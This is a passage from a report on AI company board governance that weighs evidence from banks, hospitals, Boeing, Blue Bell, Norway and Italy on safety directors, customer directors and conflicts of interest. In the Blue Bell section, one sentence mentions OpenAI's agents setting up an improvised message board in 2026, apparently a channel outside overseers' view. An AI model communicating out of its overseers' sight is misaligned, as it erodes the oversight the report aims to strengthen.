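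The AI safety column shows that none of the six companies has an independent voting director with a background in AI safety on the board that runs the business. Only Anthropic has any voting directors on that board who have worked on AI safety, and both are executives whose decisions the board is supposed to check. OpenAI's two specialists sit on the Foundation's board and can only observe at OpenAI Group.

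## Evidence from other industries on expert and safety directors

None of those six boards has an independent AI safety specialist as a voting member, so nobody can measure what such a director would achieve at a frontier developer. The closest evidence comes from banks, hospitals, food companies and aircraft makers. Their directors also oversee dangers that managers understand better than they do, and researchers and courts have examined the results.

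### Why companies that appoint experts differ

Companies often choose directors because of the risks a researcher wants to study. An airline that has just had a crash may appoint a safety expert. If it then has more accidents than its rivals, the expert will look harmful, although the airline's existing problems may be the cause. A cautious airline might also appoint one, and its good record would make the expert look more useful than they are.

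Directors also choose which companies to join. CFA Institute (2016) summarised research on why riskier firms have fewer women on their boards. Women directors might make firms safer, but risky firms might also appoint fewer women, or women might prefer safer firms. Once the researchers allowed for these choices, the share of women on a board had no effect on risk. Similarly, an AI safety specialist would probably refuse a seat at a developer they thought reckless, so a simple comparison of developers would overstate how much such directors improve safety.

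The most convincing studies examine boards that changed for a reason unrelated to the company's own risks, such as a new law. Most research on expert directors lacks such an event.

### Financial experts and bank risk

Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the 2008 financial crisis and did worse during it. This is nearly the opposite of what many commentators suggested after the crisis, when they blamed bank directors who didn't understand finance.

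An early draft, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), covered 193 to 322 banks and similar firms a year from 2003 to 2008, each with more than $1 billion in assets. Some of its figures may have changed before publication. Financial experts made up only 22% of the firms' independent directors in 2003 and 27% in 2008. The firms' shares lost about 40% on average in 2007 and 2008, and a bank whose proportion of experts was one standard deviation higher (a typical gap between banks) lost about 5% more. Among the larger banks, those with more experts also held less capital to absorb losses.

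The link is fragile. When Minton and colleagues accounted for each bank's property loans, mortgage securities and deposits, it disappeared in the full sample and remained only among the larger half of banks. They also had no outside event that changed the boards, so banks that wanted to take more risk may have appointed more financial experts. In a 2012 version of the paper, they did rule out one such explanation, that powerful chief executives picked financial experts to rubber-stamp their plans.

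Their preferred explanation is that the experts did what shareholders wanted. Deposit insurance and the prospect of a government rescue shift some of a bank's losses to other people, so shareholders can gain from risks that are bad for everyone else. Directors who understand complex investments are better able to approve such risks. But *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015) found a similar pattern at 200 German cooperative banks from 2004 to 2009. Banks whose boards had more expertise took more risk and performed no better. Members own these banks and the shares aren't traded, so shareholder pressure to raise the share price is a less likely cause there. Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck suggest that entrepreneurs on the boards were overconfident.

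Who counted as an expert also matters. Minton and colleagues included finance chiefs of ordinary companies, business professors and hedge fund managers, and only 12% of their experts were commercial bankers. Many of these people knew how to make money from an investment but had never needed to work out how a bank might fail. The equivalent at an AI company would be a technical director who has built and sold models but never tried to break one. A board that wants someone to look for dangers should appoint a safety director as well, and probably shouldn't pay that person mostly in shares.

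### Strong risk managers

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) scored the risk controls at the 74 largest listed American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was among its five best-paid executives and earned a lot relative to the chief executive, and if the directors overseeing risk had banking experience and met often.

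Banks with higher scores in 2006 held fewer risky mortgage securities when the crisis began. Over 2000 to 2008, a rise of one standard deviation in a bank's score was associated with a fall of 0.62 standard deviations in its tail risk, meaning its average share-price loss on the market's worst days. This effect is large, and permanent differences between banks can't explain it because the estimate compares each bank with itself over time. The version published in 2013, *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, covers 1995 to 2010 and also reports higher returns on assets at banks with higher scores.

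A change of attitude could still explain the result, since a bank that grew more cautious might promote its risk officer and cut its risks in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this by predicting each bank's score from earlier years' data, which helps but can't fully rule out this explanation. Their score also combines directors' experience with executives' pay, so it doesn't show how much the directors contributed.

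The two sets of findings are compatible. Financial knowledge alone didn't restrain banks, but having a senior person whose job was to restrain them seems to have helped. So a safety director on an AI company's board can do more if the company's head of safety speaks to the board directly and is senior enough to argue with the people who want to launch.

Knowing how to question experts may matter as well. *Banking on the Lawyers* (2023) found that banks with lawyers on their boards took more risk in normal times and less in a crisis, and were worth more. The paper attributes this partly to lawyers' training in examining opposing arguments and partly to their skill at explaining several experts' information to a board. It may also be that well-run banks are more likely to recruit lawyers. Still, the finding gives some support to OpenAI's choice of Nicole Seligman, a lawyer, for its Safety and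 Security Committee.

### The rule that large banks must have a risk expert

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American response to the crisis, is the nearest thing to a law requiring a safety director. It requires large banks to have a board risk committee with at least one expert experienced in "identifying, assessing, and managing risk exposures of large, complex firms". According to Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, the committee must also be separate from other committees, have an independent chair and meet at least quarterly, and all its members should understand risk management. The law originally covered publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets, and Congress raised the threshold to $50 billion in 2018. Banks with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer.

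The chair of a big bank's risk committee has to be independent, but the committee's risk expert doesn't. Congress may have set the stricter test only for the chair because it accepted that people who understand a big bank's risks usually have ties to banking. An AI company could do the same by giving its safety committee an independent chair and a specialist with some industry ties.

The law forced some banks to set up committees they hadn't wanted, which gave researchers a good test. Balasubramanyan and colleagues compared those banks with others that already had a committee when the law passed, and compared banks just above the $10 billion line with banks just below it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023) gives their later results, which run to 2018. Of 120 versions of the analysis, 3% showed a significant fall in risk, 14%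 a significant rise and 83% no significant change. At the usual threshold for significance, chance alone would produce falls in about 2.5% of versions, so there is no sign that the committees reduced risk.

But the study provides little evidence about experts. Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not tell from directors' published biographies whether a committee really had a risk expert, so they recorded only whether the committee existed, was separate, met quarterly and had an independent chair. The 2019 paper also covered only 94 banks, and regulators were changing many other rules at the same time. Risk fell across the banking industry after the law passed, and the committees may have added little to the effect of stricter capital rules and stress tests.

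A board can have a risk committee without much expertise on it, as JPMorgan Chase did in 2012. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) notes that the bank had both a risk committee and a chief risk officer when its London traders lost $6 billion that year. None of the committee's three members had managed risk at a large bank. They were the head of a family investment company, the chief executive of the manufacturer Honeywell and the president of a natural history museum.

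Banks that voluntarily set up risk committees and gave them more risk expertise had somewhat fewer bad assets and higher returns for the risk they took, though they may have been better banks to begin with. A law that made every AI developer appoint a safety director would probably disappoint if companies could satisfy it just by giving a director the title. The law would need to define the required expertise precisely enough for an outsider to check that the director has it.

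### Hospital boards and the quality of care

Hospitals are a useful comparison for AI developers because the worst mistakes of both hurt people who don't own them. Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein asked the chairs of American hospital boards how they oversaw the quality of care, and 722 replied. Only 44% put quality among the top two criteria for judging their chief executive, according to O'Reilly (2009). HealthLeaders Media reported that the other options included financial performance, business strategy and patient satisfaction. Hospitals whose boards gave quality a high priority scored better on national measures of care.

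In *Hospital governance and the quality of care*, Jha and Epstein (2010) found that few board chairs reported any training in quality, and that boards of high-performing and low-performing hospitals behaved very differently. But they surveyed each hospital only once, so the difference may arise because boards find it easier to care about quality when results are good. Chairs also described their own boards, which probably made the boards sound more attentive than they were.

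A later survey by Jha and co-authors weakens the case for expertise on its own. It covered 132 of 171 English board chairs, who knew more about quality than American chairs and spent more of their time on it. But the link between the board's attention to quality and the hospital's results was generally weaker in England. The national health system sets many of English hospitals' targets, which may leave less for a board to change.

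Chairs in both countries greatly overestimated how good their hospitals were. The same finding probably applies to AI companies, because a board that sees only its own company's test results cannot tell whether they are good. Directors could ask for the same tests on rivals' public models, or have an outside evaluator rank the company against others. A safety director from outside the company would be more likely to know what good results look like.

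Tsai, Jha and colleagues linked clinical quality to what both boards and managers do in *Hospital Board and Management Practices are Strongly Related to Hospital Performance* (2015). Millar, Mannion and colleagues reviewed the research in *Hospital Board Oversight of Quality and Patient Safety*. They associated effective oversight with well-informed and skilled directors, but called the field "relatively inchoate".

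### Boards with mixed backgrounds

An AI company's board might also benefit from having directors who differ from one another, whatever each of them knows. *Board diversity, firm risk, and corporate policies* (Bernile, Bhagwat and Yonker, 2016) studied this at large American companies outside finance and utilities, using 21,572 yearly observations from 1996 to 2014. Its diversity index combined differences in gender, age, ethnicity, place of education and financial expertise with directors' experience on other boards.

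In a simple comparison, companies whose boards were one standard deviation more diverse had annual share-price volatility 0.8 percentage points lower. To test whether diversity was the cause, Bernile and colleagues used airline routes. Directors prefer boards they can reach by a direct flight, so a company with direct flights to places with a more diverse pool of potential directors tends to have a more diverse board. Using this method, they estimated that the same increase in diversity cut volatility by 24 percentage points.

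Bernile and colleagues argue that risky companies deliberately choose diverse boards, which hides most of the benefit in a simple comparison. That could partly explain why the estimate based on flight routes is thirty times larger. But flight routes predicted actual diversity only loosely, and a weak predictor can greatly exaggerate an effect. Direct flights to varied cities might also affect a company in other ways, for example by bringing it different customers or staff, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

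In their 2018 summary of the published article, Bernile and colleagues add that diverse boards obtained more patents per dollar of research spending, and that no single kind of diversity explained the results. Diverse boards steadied their companies less when markets were volatile, perhaps because a varied board takes longer to agree. AI developers work under constant time pressure, so they may benefit less than the average company did. They can make up some of the difference by agreeing in advance which test results would delay a launch.

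### The dispute over Norway's quota

In 2005 Norway's government gave public limited companies two years to meet a legal requirement that women hold roughly 40% of their shareholder-elected board seats, and threatened to liquidate those that didn't comply. The requirement is relevant to AI because it shows what happens when many companies must find a particular kind of director at the same time.

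Ahern and Dittmar (2012), in *The Changing of the Boards*, concluded that the quota was costly. When a minister first backed it, in February 2002, the shares of 94 companies on the Oslo exchange fell by an average of 2.57% over five days relative to similar American companies, and the shares of companies with no women directors fell most. Ahern and Dittmar also estimated that the law later reduced the ratio of market value to assets by about 20% at companies with all-male boards.

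Eckbo, Nygaard and Thorburn (2022), in *Valuation Effects of Norway’s Board Gender-Quota Law Revisited*, dispute both findings:

- **The timing.** The minister announced his support on a Friday and withdrew it on the Saturday. Shares barely moved on the Friday and fell by 2% on the Monday, after investors had learned that a quota was less likely.
- **The margin of error.** Share prices tend to move together, so 94 companies in the same week don't provide 94 independent pieces of evidence. With a typical correlation of 0.1 between any two companies' daily returns, the true margin of error is 3.2 times as wide as the simple calculation suggests. After this correction, the fall was no longer statistically significant.
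- **The long-run loss.** Companies with no women directors were mostly small, and small companies suffered more in the financial crisis. The loss stopped being significant when Eckbo and colleagues left out just five large companies that the government controlled.

Eckbo and colleagues have the stronger argument, particularly on the timing. They have shown that Ahern and Dittmar's evidence fails, but their corrected margin of error is wide enough that the quota could still have caused a modest loss or gain. Kuzmina and Melentyeva (2022), in *Gender Diversity in Corporate Boards*, even find that women directors raised companies' value in several European countries. Their method uses the rounding in percentage rules. In Norway, a board of six needs three women (50%) and a board of eight also needs three (37.5%), so companies of similar size can have different shares of women for arithmetical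 reasons.

Eckbo and colleagues think Norway's quota for women on boards did little harm because the country had enough qualified women. AI developers would have more trouble with a rule requiring independent safety specialists on their boards, because such specialists are much scarcer. Such a rule might work better if it allowed candidates from related fields, such as nuclear safety or infectious disease, and gave companies a couple of years to find them.

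### Technology and AI expertise

There is much less research on directors who understand technology. In 2019 Peter Weill and colleagues at MIT searched the biographies of directors at large American companies and called a board digitally savvy if at least three of its members had relevant experience. About a quarter of the boards qualified, and their companies grew faster and earned more on their assets than the rest. But companies that depend on technology tend to appoint such directors, and many of those companies did well in those years for other reasons.

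In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed making listed companies disclose which directors had expertise in cybersecurity, which might have given researchers better data. It dropped the requirement from the final rule in 2023, largely because it accepted that managers do most of the work of preventing attacks. Researchers therefore still rely on what companies choose to disclose.

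Thompson and colleagues report that boards are recruiting directors with AI skills and listing those skills in their disclosures, and that nearly 75% of S&P 500 companies call AI a material risk. They don't measure whether any of this improves decisions, and the evidence from banks gives reason to doubt that it does. The banks used the word "risk" an average of 170 times in their annual reports in 2005 and 322 times in 2015, but Balasubramanyan and colleagues found that the new risk committees made no measurable difference to how much risk the banks took.

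### Blue Bell and the duty to oversee safety

Court cases can show in detail what a board knew. In early 2015, ice cream from the Texas company Blue Bell Creameries caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, that killed three people. The company recalled all its products, closed its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers. It then ran so short of cash that it had to accept an investment that diluted its shareholders. One shareholder, Jack Marchand, sued the directors on the company's behalf.

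Delaware's rule on oversight comes from the *Caremark* case of 1996. Directors are disloyal if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting the company's central risks to them, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. Shareholders rarely win such cases because they have to show bad faith, not just poor oversight. A lower court dismissed Marchand's claim.

The Delaware Supreme Court revived it in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell made only ice cream, so food safety was "mission critical" to the company. Yet according to the complaint:

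- no board committee was responsible for food safety;
- managers had no procedure for telling the board about food safety problems;
- the board had no regular time for discussing the subject;
- managers received ten positive tests for listeria in 2014, and the board's minutes didn't mention them;
- managers did give the board some favourable reports.

The directors argued that Blue Bell had safety manuals and that government inspectors visited its plants. The court held that managers' compliance with regulations didn't show that the board itself had tried to monitor safety. The parties later settled for $60 million, so no trial tested the allegations.

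More expertise might not have helped Blue Bell's board. Any director would have understood that listeria in an ice cream factory was dangerous if anyone had told them, but the board had no rule that such results must be reported to it. An AI developer's board needs a similar rule, and it also needs directors who can interpret results less obvious than a positive test for bacteria. Even if OpenAI's directors heard about the agents' improvised message board in 2026, only a director with a technical or safety background would likely have seen why it mattered.

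Directors' legal duty to oversee safety may be weaker for AI than for food. In 2022 a Delaware judge dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose product Russian hackers had used to reach thousands of customers. The board had allegedly gone more than two years without discussing cybersecurity. The judge called its oversight poor but saw no bad faith, and stressed that the directors hadn't let the company break the law. Blue Bell had to follow detailed rules for food plants, while few laws specify how to test an AI model. But a law California passed in 2025 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. A board with no way of knowing whether its company follows the framework would be closer to the position of Blue Bell's board than to that of SolarWinds'.

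### Boeing before and after the 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing had designed the software to rely on one sensor at a time and had left the software out of pilots' manuals.

Boeing's board included directors who knew aviation. Lawrence Kellner had run Continental Airlines, David Calhoun had led General Electric's aircraft engine business, and Edmund Giambastiani was a retired admiral who had commanded a nuclear submarine. But shareholders who sued the board in Delaware alleged that no committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and that the board did not regularly discuss it and had no system for bringing employees' safety complaints to directors. The directors did not discuss the first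 crash together until an optional phone call more than three weeks later. In September 2021 the judge allowed the case to proceed, relying heavily on *Marchand*.

Boeing had by then changed its board. It set up an aerospace safety committee in 2019, and that December it dismissed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, and replaced him with Calhoun, who had been on the board throughout. Its new directors included John Richardson, a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear reactors; Stayce Harris, a former airline pilot and air force general; and David Joyce, who had led General Electric's aviation business.

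The directors settled in November 2021 without admitting fault. Their insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million. The company agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety within a year, to keep at least three directors with safety experience, and to appoint an ombudsperson to hear concerns from certain employees. David Gitlin, who had spent years in senior jobs at an aerospace supplier, joined the board in June 2022.

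In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew off a new 737 MAX in flight over Oregon. Nobody died. Investigators found that Boeing's workers had removed four bolts during a repair and never put them back. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's failure to give its factory workers enough training, guidance and oversight. A month after the accident, a group of experts reported to Congress, at its request, that employees and senior managers saw the company's safety culture very differently, and that some employees feared retaliation if they raised problems.

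Regulators capped Boeing's production of the planes at 38 a month. Kellner, by then the chair, left the board in May 2024, and Kelly Ortberg, an engineer, took over from Calhoun in August. In October 2025 regulators raised the cap to 42 a month, and in November a judge granted the government's request to dismiss the criminal case over the crashes.

The appointments didn't prevent another serious failure. They may still have helped, since Gitlin had been on the board for only 19 months and nobody knows how many defects the new committee caught. But even a director who knows aircraft relies on factory workers to report problems such as missing bolts, and the expert panel's findings suggest that some of them were afraid to do so. The ombudsperson may therefore have been a more important part of the settlement than the new director.

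### Applying this evidence to AI companies

The effect sizes in these studies are of little use for AI. Researchers judged banks and ordinary companies mainly by their share prices, which would reflect harm to outsiders only if the company expected to pay for it. An AI developer's shares could therefore rise for months after it released a dangerous model.

Near misses would be a better measure. Developers could record how many serious incidents they had, how long each took to reach the board, and whether a director or an outsider asked about it first. If several companies published these records in the same format, researchers could eventually compare boards with and without safety directors, though they would still have to account for how companies choose their directors.

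The evidence on incentives applies better to AI companies. The experts Minton and colleagues studied seem to have used their knowledge on behalf of the people they answered to. A safety expert whom Elon Musk can remove from SpaceX's board, or who owns a lot of its shares, might become the most persuasive defender of an early release. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust are better placed to appoint someone who will use the same knowledge to slow a release.

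The Blue Bell and Boeing cases also suggest that, before accepting a seat, a safety director should ask for more than private access to the people who run the tests. The most useful additional terms would be a written list of results that managers must report within days and protection for employees who contact the director. A company can grant both without changing its charter, and a refusal would give the candidate some indication of how it would treat their advice.

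## Evidence from other industries on customer directors and conflicts

Customer directors are harder to study than bankers or safety experts because companies rarely say they chose a director for knowing what customers want. The closest evidence is about directors from related industries, the board seats German law gives to workers, and businesses whose customers elect the board. Researchers know more about conflicts of interest, especially what happens when competitors share a director.

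### Directors from related industries

In *Board Expertise*, Dass, Kini and colleagues (2014) studied directors who also hold a post at a company in an industry that sells to the firm or buys from it. They point out that since antitrust law rules out competitors' directors, people from related industries are the most likely substitutes.

These directors had a significant effect on a firm's value and performance, especially when the firm had trouble getting information about the related industries. They also helped firms cope with shocks and shortened the time between paying suppliers and collecting from customers. But firms with more market power were more likely to have such directors, and market power can itself improve performance, so the directors may be responsible for only part of the improvement.

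Their advice seems to help companies plan. *Directors' Informational Role in Corporate Voluntary Disclosure* reports that managers' forecasts were more accurate when more such directors sat on the board, particularly when firms faced more uncertainty. This was also true where the directors were unlikely to be monitoring managers, which suggests that the link came from their advice. An AI developer could use this kind of help because it has to forecast demand years ahead when it signs a contract for computing power.

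Dass and colleagues classified directors by industry, so a director could count as coming from a customer industry without working for one of the firm's own customers. An AI developer could likewise learn what banks need from an executive at a bank that isn't its customer, which would avoid a conflict of interest over a contract with that bank.

A customer's link to the board can harm the company. Barone, Mirenda and Mocetti studied bank lending to firms that shared directors with the bank, and found that these customers' advantages came mainly from favouritism rather than better information. At an AI company, favouritism might mean a discount, priority when computing power is short, or a quiet exemption from the usage rules.

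### Workers' seats in Germany

German stock corporations have a supervisory board that appoints and can dismiss the executive board. The law used to reserve a third of the supervisory seats for workers' representatives. A reform abolished this requirement for corporations founded after August 1994 but kept it for older ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compared corporations founded before and after that date, and used limited liability companies, which the reform didn't affect, as a check.

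Jäger and colleagues found that workers' seats on the board had no effect on wages or on how far companies shared their profits with workers. Wage effects were no larger in highly profitable industries, where workers had more to gain. They also found that companies with worker directors had 40 to 50% more capital in the long run, although investors might have been expected to hold back for fear that workers would claim the returns.

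Giving workers a third of the board seats didn't raise their pay, so giving customers one seat in nine probably won't lower the prices they pay. The result is also mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that stakeholders' directors would take advantage of the company. But workers' representatives answer to a large group, whose pay rise would be expensive and easy to see, while an executive from one big customer could benefit from a contract that few people ever read.

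### Boards that customers elect

At many cooperatives and mutuals, customers elect the whole board, but few customers vote. In 2016 the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, an American research group, reported that turnout was below 10% at nearly three-quarters of rural electric cooperatives. Low turnout gives managers and sitting directors more influence over who wins. At Nationwide, a British building society owned by its customers, members can tick one box to support everything the board recommends. Its board bought the bank Virgin Money for £2.9 billion in 2024 without a members' vote.

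Elected directors may also lack the knowledge to control managers. Members of Britain's Co-operative Group, which runs food shops and funeral homes, used to choose its board through layers of regional elections. In 2013 the group's bank revealed a £1.5 billion shortfall in its capital. Paul Myners, a former government minister, reviewed the group's governance and concluded that its directors didn't have the experience to oversee such a large and complicated business. In 2014 members approved a board made up mostly of independent professionals, with a few directors elected by members. They also approved a council of 100 members to hold the board to account.

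The Co-operative Group's solution would suit an AI company better than the group's old board would. An election among chatbot users would probably attract even fewer voters than one at an electricity cooperative, because many users pay nothing.

### Councils and panels

A company can consult customers without giving them a vote on the board. In the comparison below, a council is a standing group that meets with the company's leaders, and a panel is a larger group of users who test products or answer questions.

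| | Board seat | Customer council | User panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company learns | One buyer's needs in detail | The needs of a dozen or more kinds of buyer | How ordinary users behave and what confuses them |
| What customers learn | Nearly everything the board sees | What the company chooses to show them | Only what they need for the test |
| Power | One vote | Advice, unless the company agrees to more | None |
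| Conflict of interest | Serious, because the director sees prices and plans | Moderate, because members may seek favours or hear about one another's plans | Slight |

A council seems the best of the three for most questions about what customers need, partly because its members don't need to see secret prices. But managers can ignore its advice.

Scotland's water regulator got round this by letting a Customer Forum negotiate the 2015–2021 business plan with Scottish Water, a publicly owned monopoly, and indicating that it would accept a reasonable agreement. The Forum and Scottish Water agreed to keep household price rises below inflation. AI developers have no price regulator to back such a deal, but a developer could let its council add items to the board's agenda and promise to publish an answer within, say, 60 days.

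### When Italy banned shared bank directors

A director who serves two competitors is a more serious problem than a customer director. The best evidence comes from Italy, where an emergency decree of December 2011 barred anyone from holding senior posts at two competing banking groups. Directors had until the end of April 2012 to choose which post to keep. The government was trying to avoid default and had been in office for less than a month, so banks had little chance to prepare or lobby.

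Barone, Schivardi and Sette (2024), in *Interlocking Directorates and Competition in Banking*, used the ban and data on 192,732 firms to measure how shared directors had affected the price of business loans. They focused on provinces where linked banks together had at least 20% of the market. Italian firms often borrow from several banks, so the researchers could compare what the same firm paid a linked bank and an unlinked one in the same quarter. They also compared the same bank's rates in provinces where it and its linked banks reached the 20% threshold and provinces where they didn't.

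After the ban, rates at the previously linked banks fell by an average of 0.14 percentage points relative to other banks. After three years the gap had reached 0.29 points, or about €2,900 a year on a €1 million credit line. The saving was modest compared with the earlier average rate of 9.3%, but only 138 of 7,066 bank directors had held more than one post. The linked banks didn't cut their lending, and firms that had borrowed more from them later invested, hired and sold more.

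The comparison is unusually convincing because it is made within the same firm and the same bank, so a weak firm or a troubled bank can't explain the difference. It is less certain how thoroughly the ban worked. Ghezzi and Picciau (2022), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the Italian Interlocking Ban*, note that earlier studies reached conflicting results, although Barone and colleagues found that the links they studied had almost disappeared.

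Shared directors are most useful for collusion when competitors can't see one another's prices. AI developers publish list prices, but large customers negotiate their own, much as borrowers from Italian banks do. The directors those banks shared were disproportionately chairs, vice-chairs and chief executives, so sharing an ordinary outside director might have a smaller effect.

Bans on shared directors can miss indirect links. Barone and colleagues cite research by Colombo, which found that US airlines cut flights and raised fares when their directors sat together on the board of a company in another industry. Directors of two AI developers could also sit together on another company's board without breaking the federal ban on shared directors.

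### Shared directors and research races

Competitors can also coordinate how much research they do. *On the Purpose of New Board Overlap Enabled by Corporate Opportunity Waivers* (Geng, Hau and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 4,251 listed companies from 1998 to 2019 to study what happened after Delaware and eight other states let companies waive their claims to business opportunities. These laws reduced the legal risk of serving two companies in the same industry.

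Among the quarter of companies that spent most heavily on research, the share of board seats linked to another company in the industry rose by 2.7 percentage points, or about one new link for every five companies. The share did not change significantly at other companies.

Geng and colleagues then tested whether companies shared directors to cooperate on research, which should raise research spending, or to compete less, which should lower it. For each 10-point rise in shared seats, research spending fell by about 16% of a company's assets, and its annual return on assets rose by 18.8 points. The new links also formed mainly between companies whose products competed, and those companies' products then became less alike.

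Better advice from well-connected directors doesn't seem to explain the rise in profits. Profits also rose at companies when one of their existing directors joined a competitor's board, even though their own board stayed the same.

The direction of these results is more credible than their size. Companies that formed links had often been losing money heavily, so they had unusually strong reasons to cut research. Delaware's law also took effect in 2000, just as the dot-com bubble burst. Comparing companies within the same industry and year reduces the crash's influence on the results but may not remove it. A simple comparison of companies with and without shared directors showed no significant link between shared directors and profits.

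Virginia Tech's *When corporate boards overlap, companies lose their edge* (2025) describes a study of more than 4,800 companies whose findings on profits differ. In industries with many shared directors, companies had weaker patents, more similar products and lower returns. The proposed explanation is that directors leak ideas from one company to another. The two studies differ on who gains, but both suggest that sharing directors weakens innovation.

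Even if it were legal, sharing a director would be a bad way to bring about the slower research race that some people worried about AI would welcome. The companies would decide privately what to cut and could easily start with safety research. They might also agree not to recruit each other's staff. *Interlocking Directorates, Competition, and Innovation* (2025) cites a 2009 investigation suggesting that shared directors had helped several technology companies coordinate how they hired engineers.

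None of this counts against directors from other industries. Barone and colleagues list several studies in which links between companies in different industries were associated with better performance, including cheaper borrowing and more innovation.

### Disclosure can make advice worse

Disclosure is the most common remedy for a conflict of interest, but it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked students to guess the value of jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and suggested a figure to estimators, who saw the jar for only about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high. Half of the advisers rewarded for high guesses had that incentive disclosed to the estimator.

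Cain's dissertation gives the full results for the 147 participants:

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Average size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Advisers may have expected estimators to discount their advice, or may have felt that a warning made exaggeration fair. Estimators discounted the advice somewhat more, but not enough to offset the added exaggeration.

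The experiment had a flaw. People tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth, and estimators who sensibly discounted it could end up further away. Cain and colleagues therefore ran another experiment using house prices instead of jars, and published it in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). Sah repeated it in 2019 and again found that disclosure made advisers more biased. The repeat showed only a weak effect on the people being advised, but Sah's combined results from both experiments showed that disclosure lost them money.

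Researchers are less sure why advisers behave this way. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* tested the related idea that people behave worse after being reminded of their own virtues, and found no support for it, even with 940 participants in the largest attempt. This weakens one explanation for the coin-jar result but doesn't overturn the result.

Other experiments have found that disclosure helps, but Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that many of these experiments make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. A director who owns shares in a chip company may sincerely believe that its chips are the best, and colleagues can't easily tell how much to discount that belief.

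Disclosure works much better when people can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers chose between a payment for accuracy and a riskier payment for high guesses, which created a conflict of interest. Without disclosure, 63% chose the payment for high guesses. When advisers knew they would have to disclose their choice, only 33% did, and the people they advised were right 35% of the time, compared with 14% without disclosure.

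A board should therefore ask candidates about their interests before appointing them, and tell them that it will publish the answers. Some candidates will then sell shares rather than have to explain them. Directors with unavoidable conflicts must still disclose them, since the law often makes approval of a deal depend on disclosure. But the other directors should write down their own view of a deal before they hear from a conflicted colleague, because any figure the colleague gives may influence them even if they try to ignore it.

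### Little evidence on recusal

No study appears to have measured whether recusal improves a company board's decisions. Medicine has more research on conflicts of interest than most fields, but when Graham, Grundy and colleagues reviewed 81 studies for *Research on policy mechanisms to address funding bias and conflicts of interest* (2025), they found that most dealt with disclosure. They concluded that disclosure did little to reduce bias and called for research on other remedies.

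Votes by a Japanese committee on gout treatment provide limited evidence about the effect of conflicts. *Comparison of Recommendations Made by Committee Members with and without Financial Conflict* compares the votes of 18 members without conflicts and eight with them. On one question, 94% of the first group and 88% of the second gave a drug treatment qualified support. On another, most members of both groups gave a qualified recommendation against treatment. Excluding the conflicted members would have changed neither result. But they may have influenced their colleagues during the discussion, and the vote counts don't measure that.

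Medical bodies differ in how much recusal they require. Of the 36 organisations in *Analysis of conflict of interest policies among organizations producing clinical practice guidelines*, 39% kept conflicted members from voting on the relevant recommendations and 33% kept them from working on that section. Only 14% made members give up their financial conflicts first. A US drug advisory committee let members with conflicts vote, and *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration* reports that they cast 74 of its 476 votes, all with official waivers.

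The word "recusal" can be vague. *Members of the Same Club*, a study of American research ethics boards, found that the boards struggled to decide whether members with conflicts could listen to a discussion or join it. At one board, these members sometimes stayed to answer questions but left before the vote. That may be a good compromise for a technical director, whose knowledge the board would otherwise lose, provided the other directors then have time to talk alone.

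Recusal also depends on people recognising their own conflicts. *ACVIM‐Endorsed Statements*, guidance for veterinary specialists, suggests that a neutral person could decide whether someone has a conflict. Publishing recusals would help outsiders check them. A 2016 guideline on artery disease from two American heart associations (AHA/ACC) lists the sections on which each committee member didn't vote. An AI company could publish a similar list each year, giving the subject of each decision but not its commercial details.

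### Which remedy fits which conflict

Recusal works best when a director's company is selling to the AI company, because the sale is a single decision. For example, a director who runs a company that makes cooling equipment for data centres can answer technical questions and then leave while the others discuss the price. Someone with no tie to the supplier should get competing offers. Favouritism can also affect small orders that never reach the board, so the audit committee should compare the supplier's prices with the market every year.

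A director whose own company has a rival product should resign, because recusal would have to cover almost everything the board discusses. The Italian evidence suggests that customers benefit when competitors stop sharing directors. Italy gives anyone who takes a second post at a competing bank 90 days to choose between the two. That seems a better deadline for an AI company than the year that American law can allow, since a developer may release several models in a year.

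An investment is usually the easiest conflict to remove, because the director can sell it before joining. Shares in a private start-up may be impossible to sell, and handing them to a trustee doesn't help much if the director still knows about them. The board should then look at what the start-up does. If it is a small supplier, recusal will probably be enough, but a large stake in a rival developer is a good reason to choose someone else. A holding in a broad index fund only needs to be disclosed.

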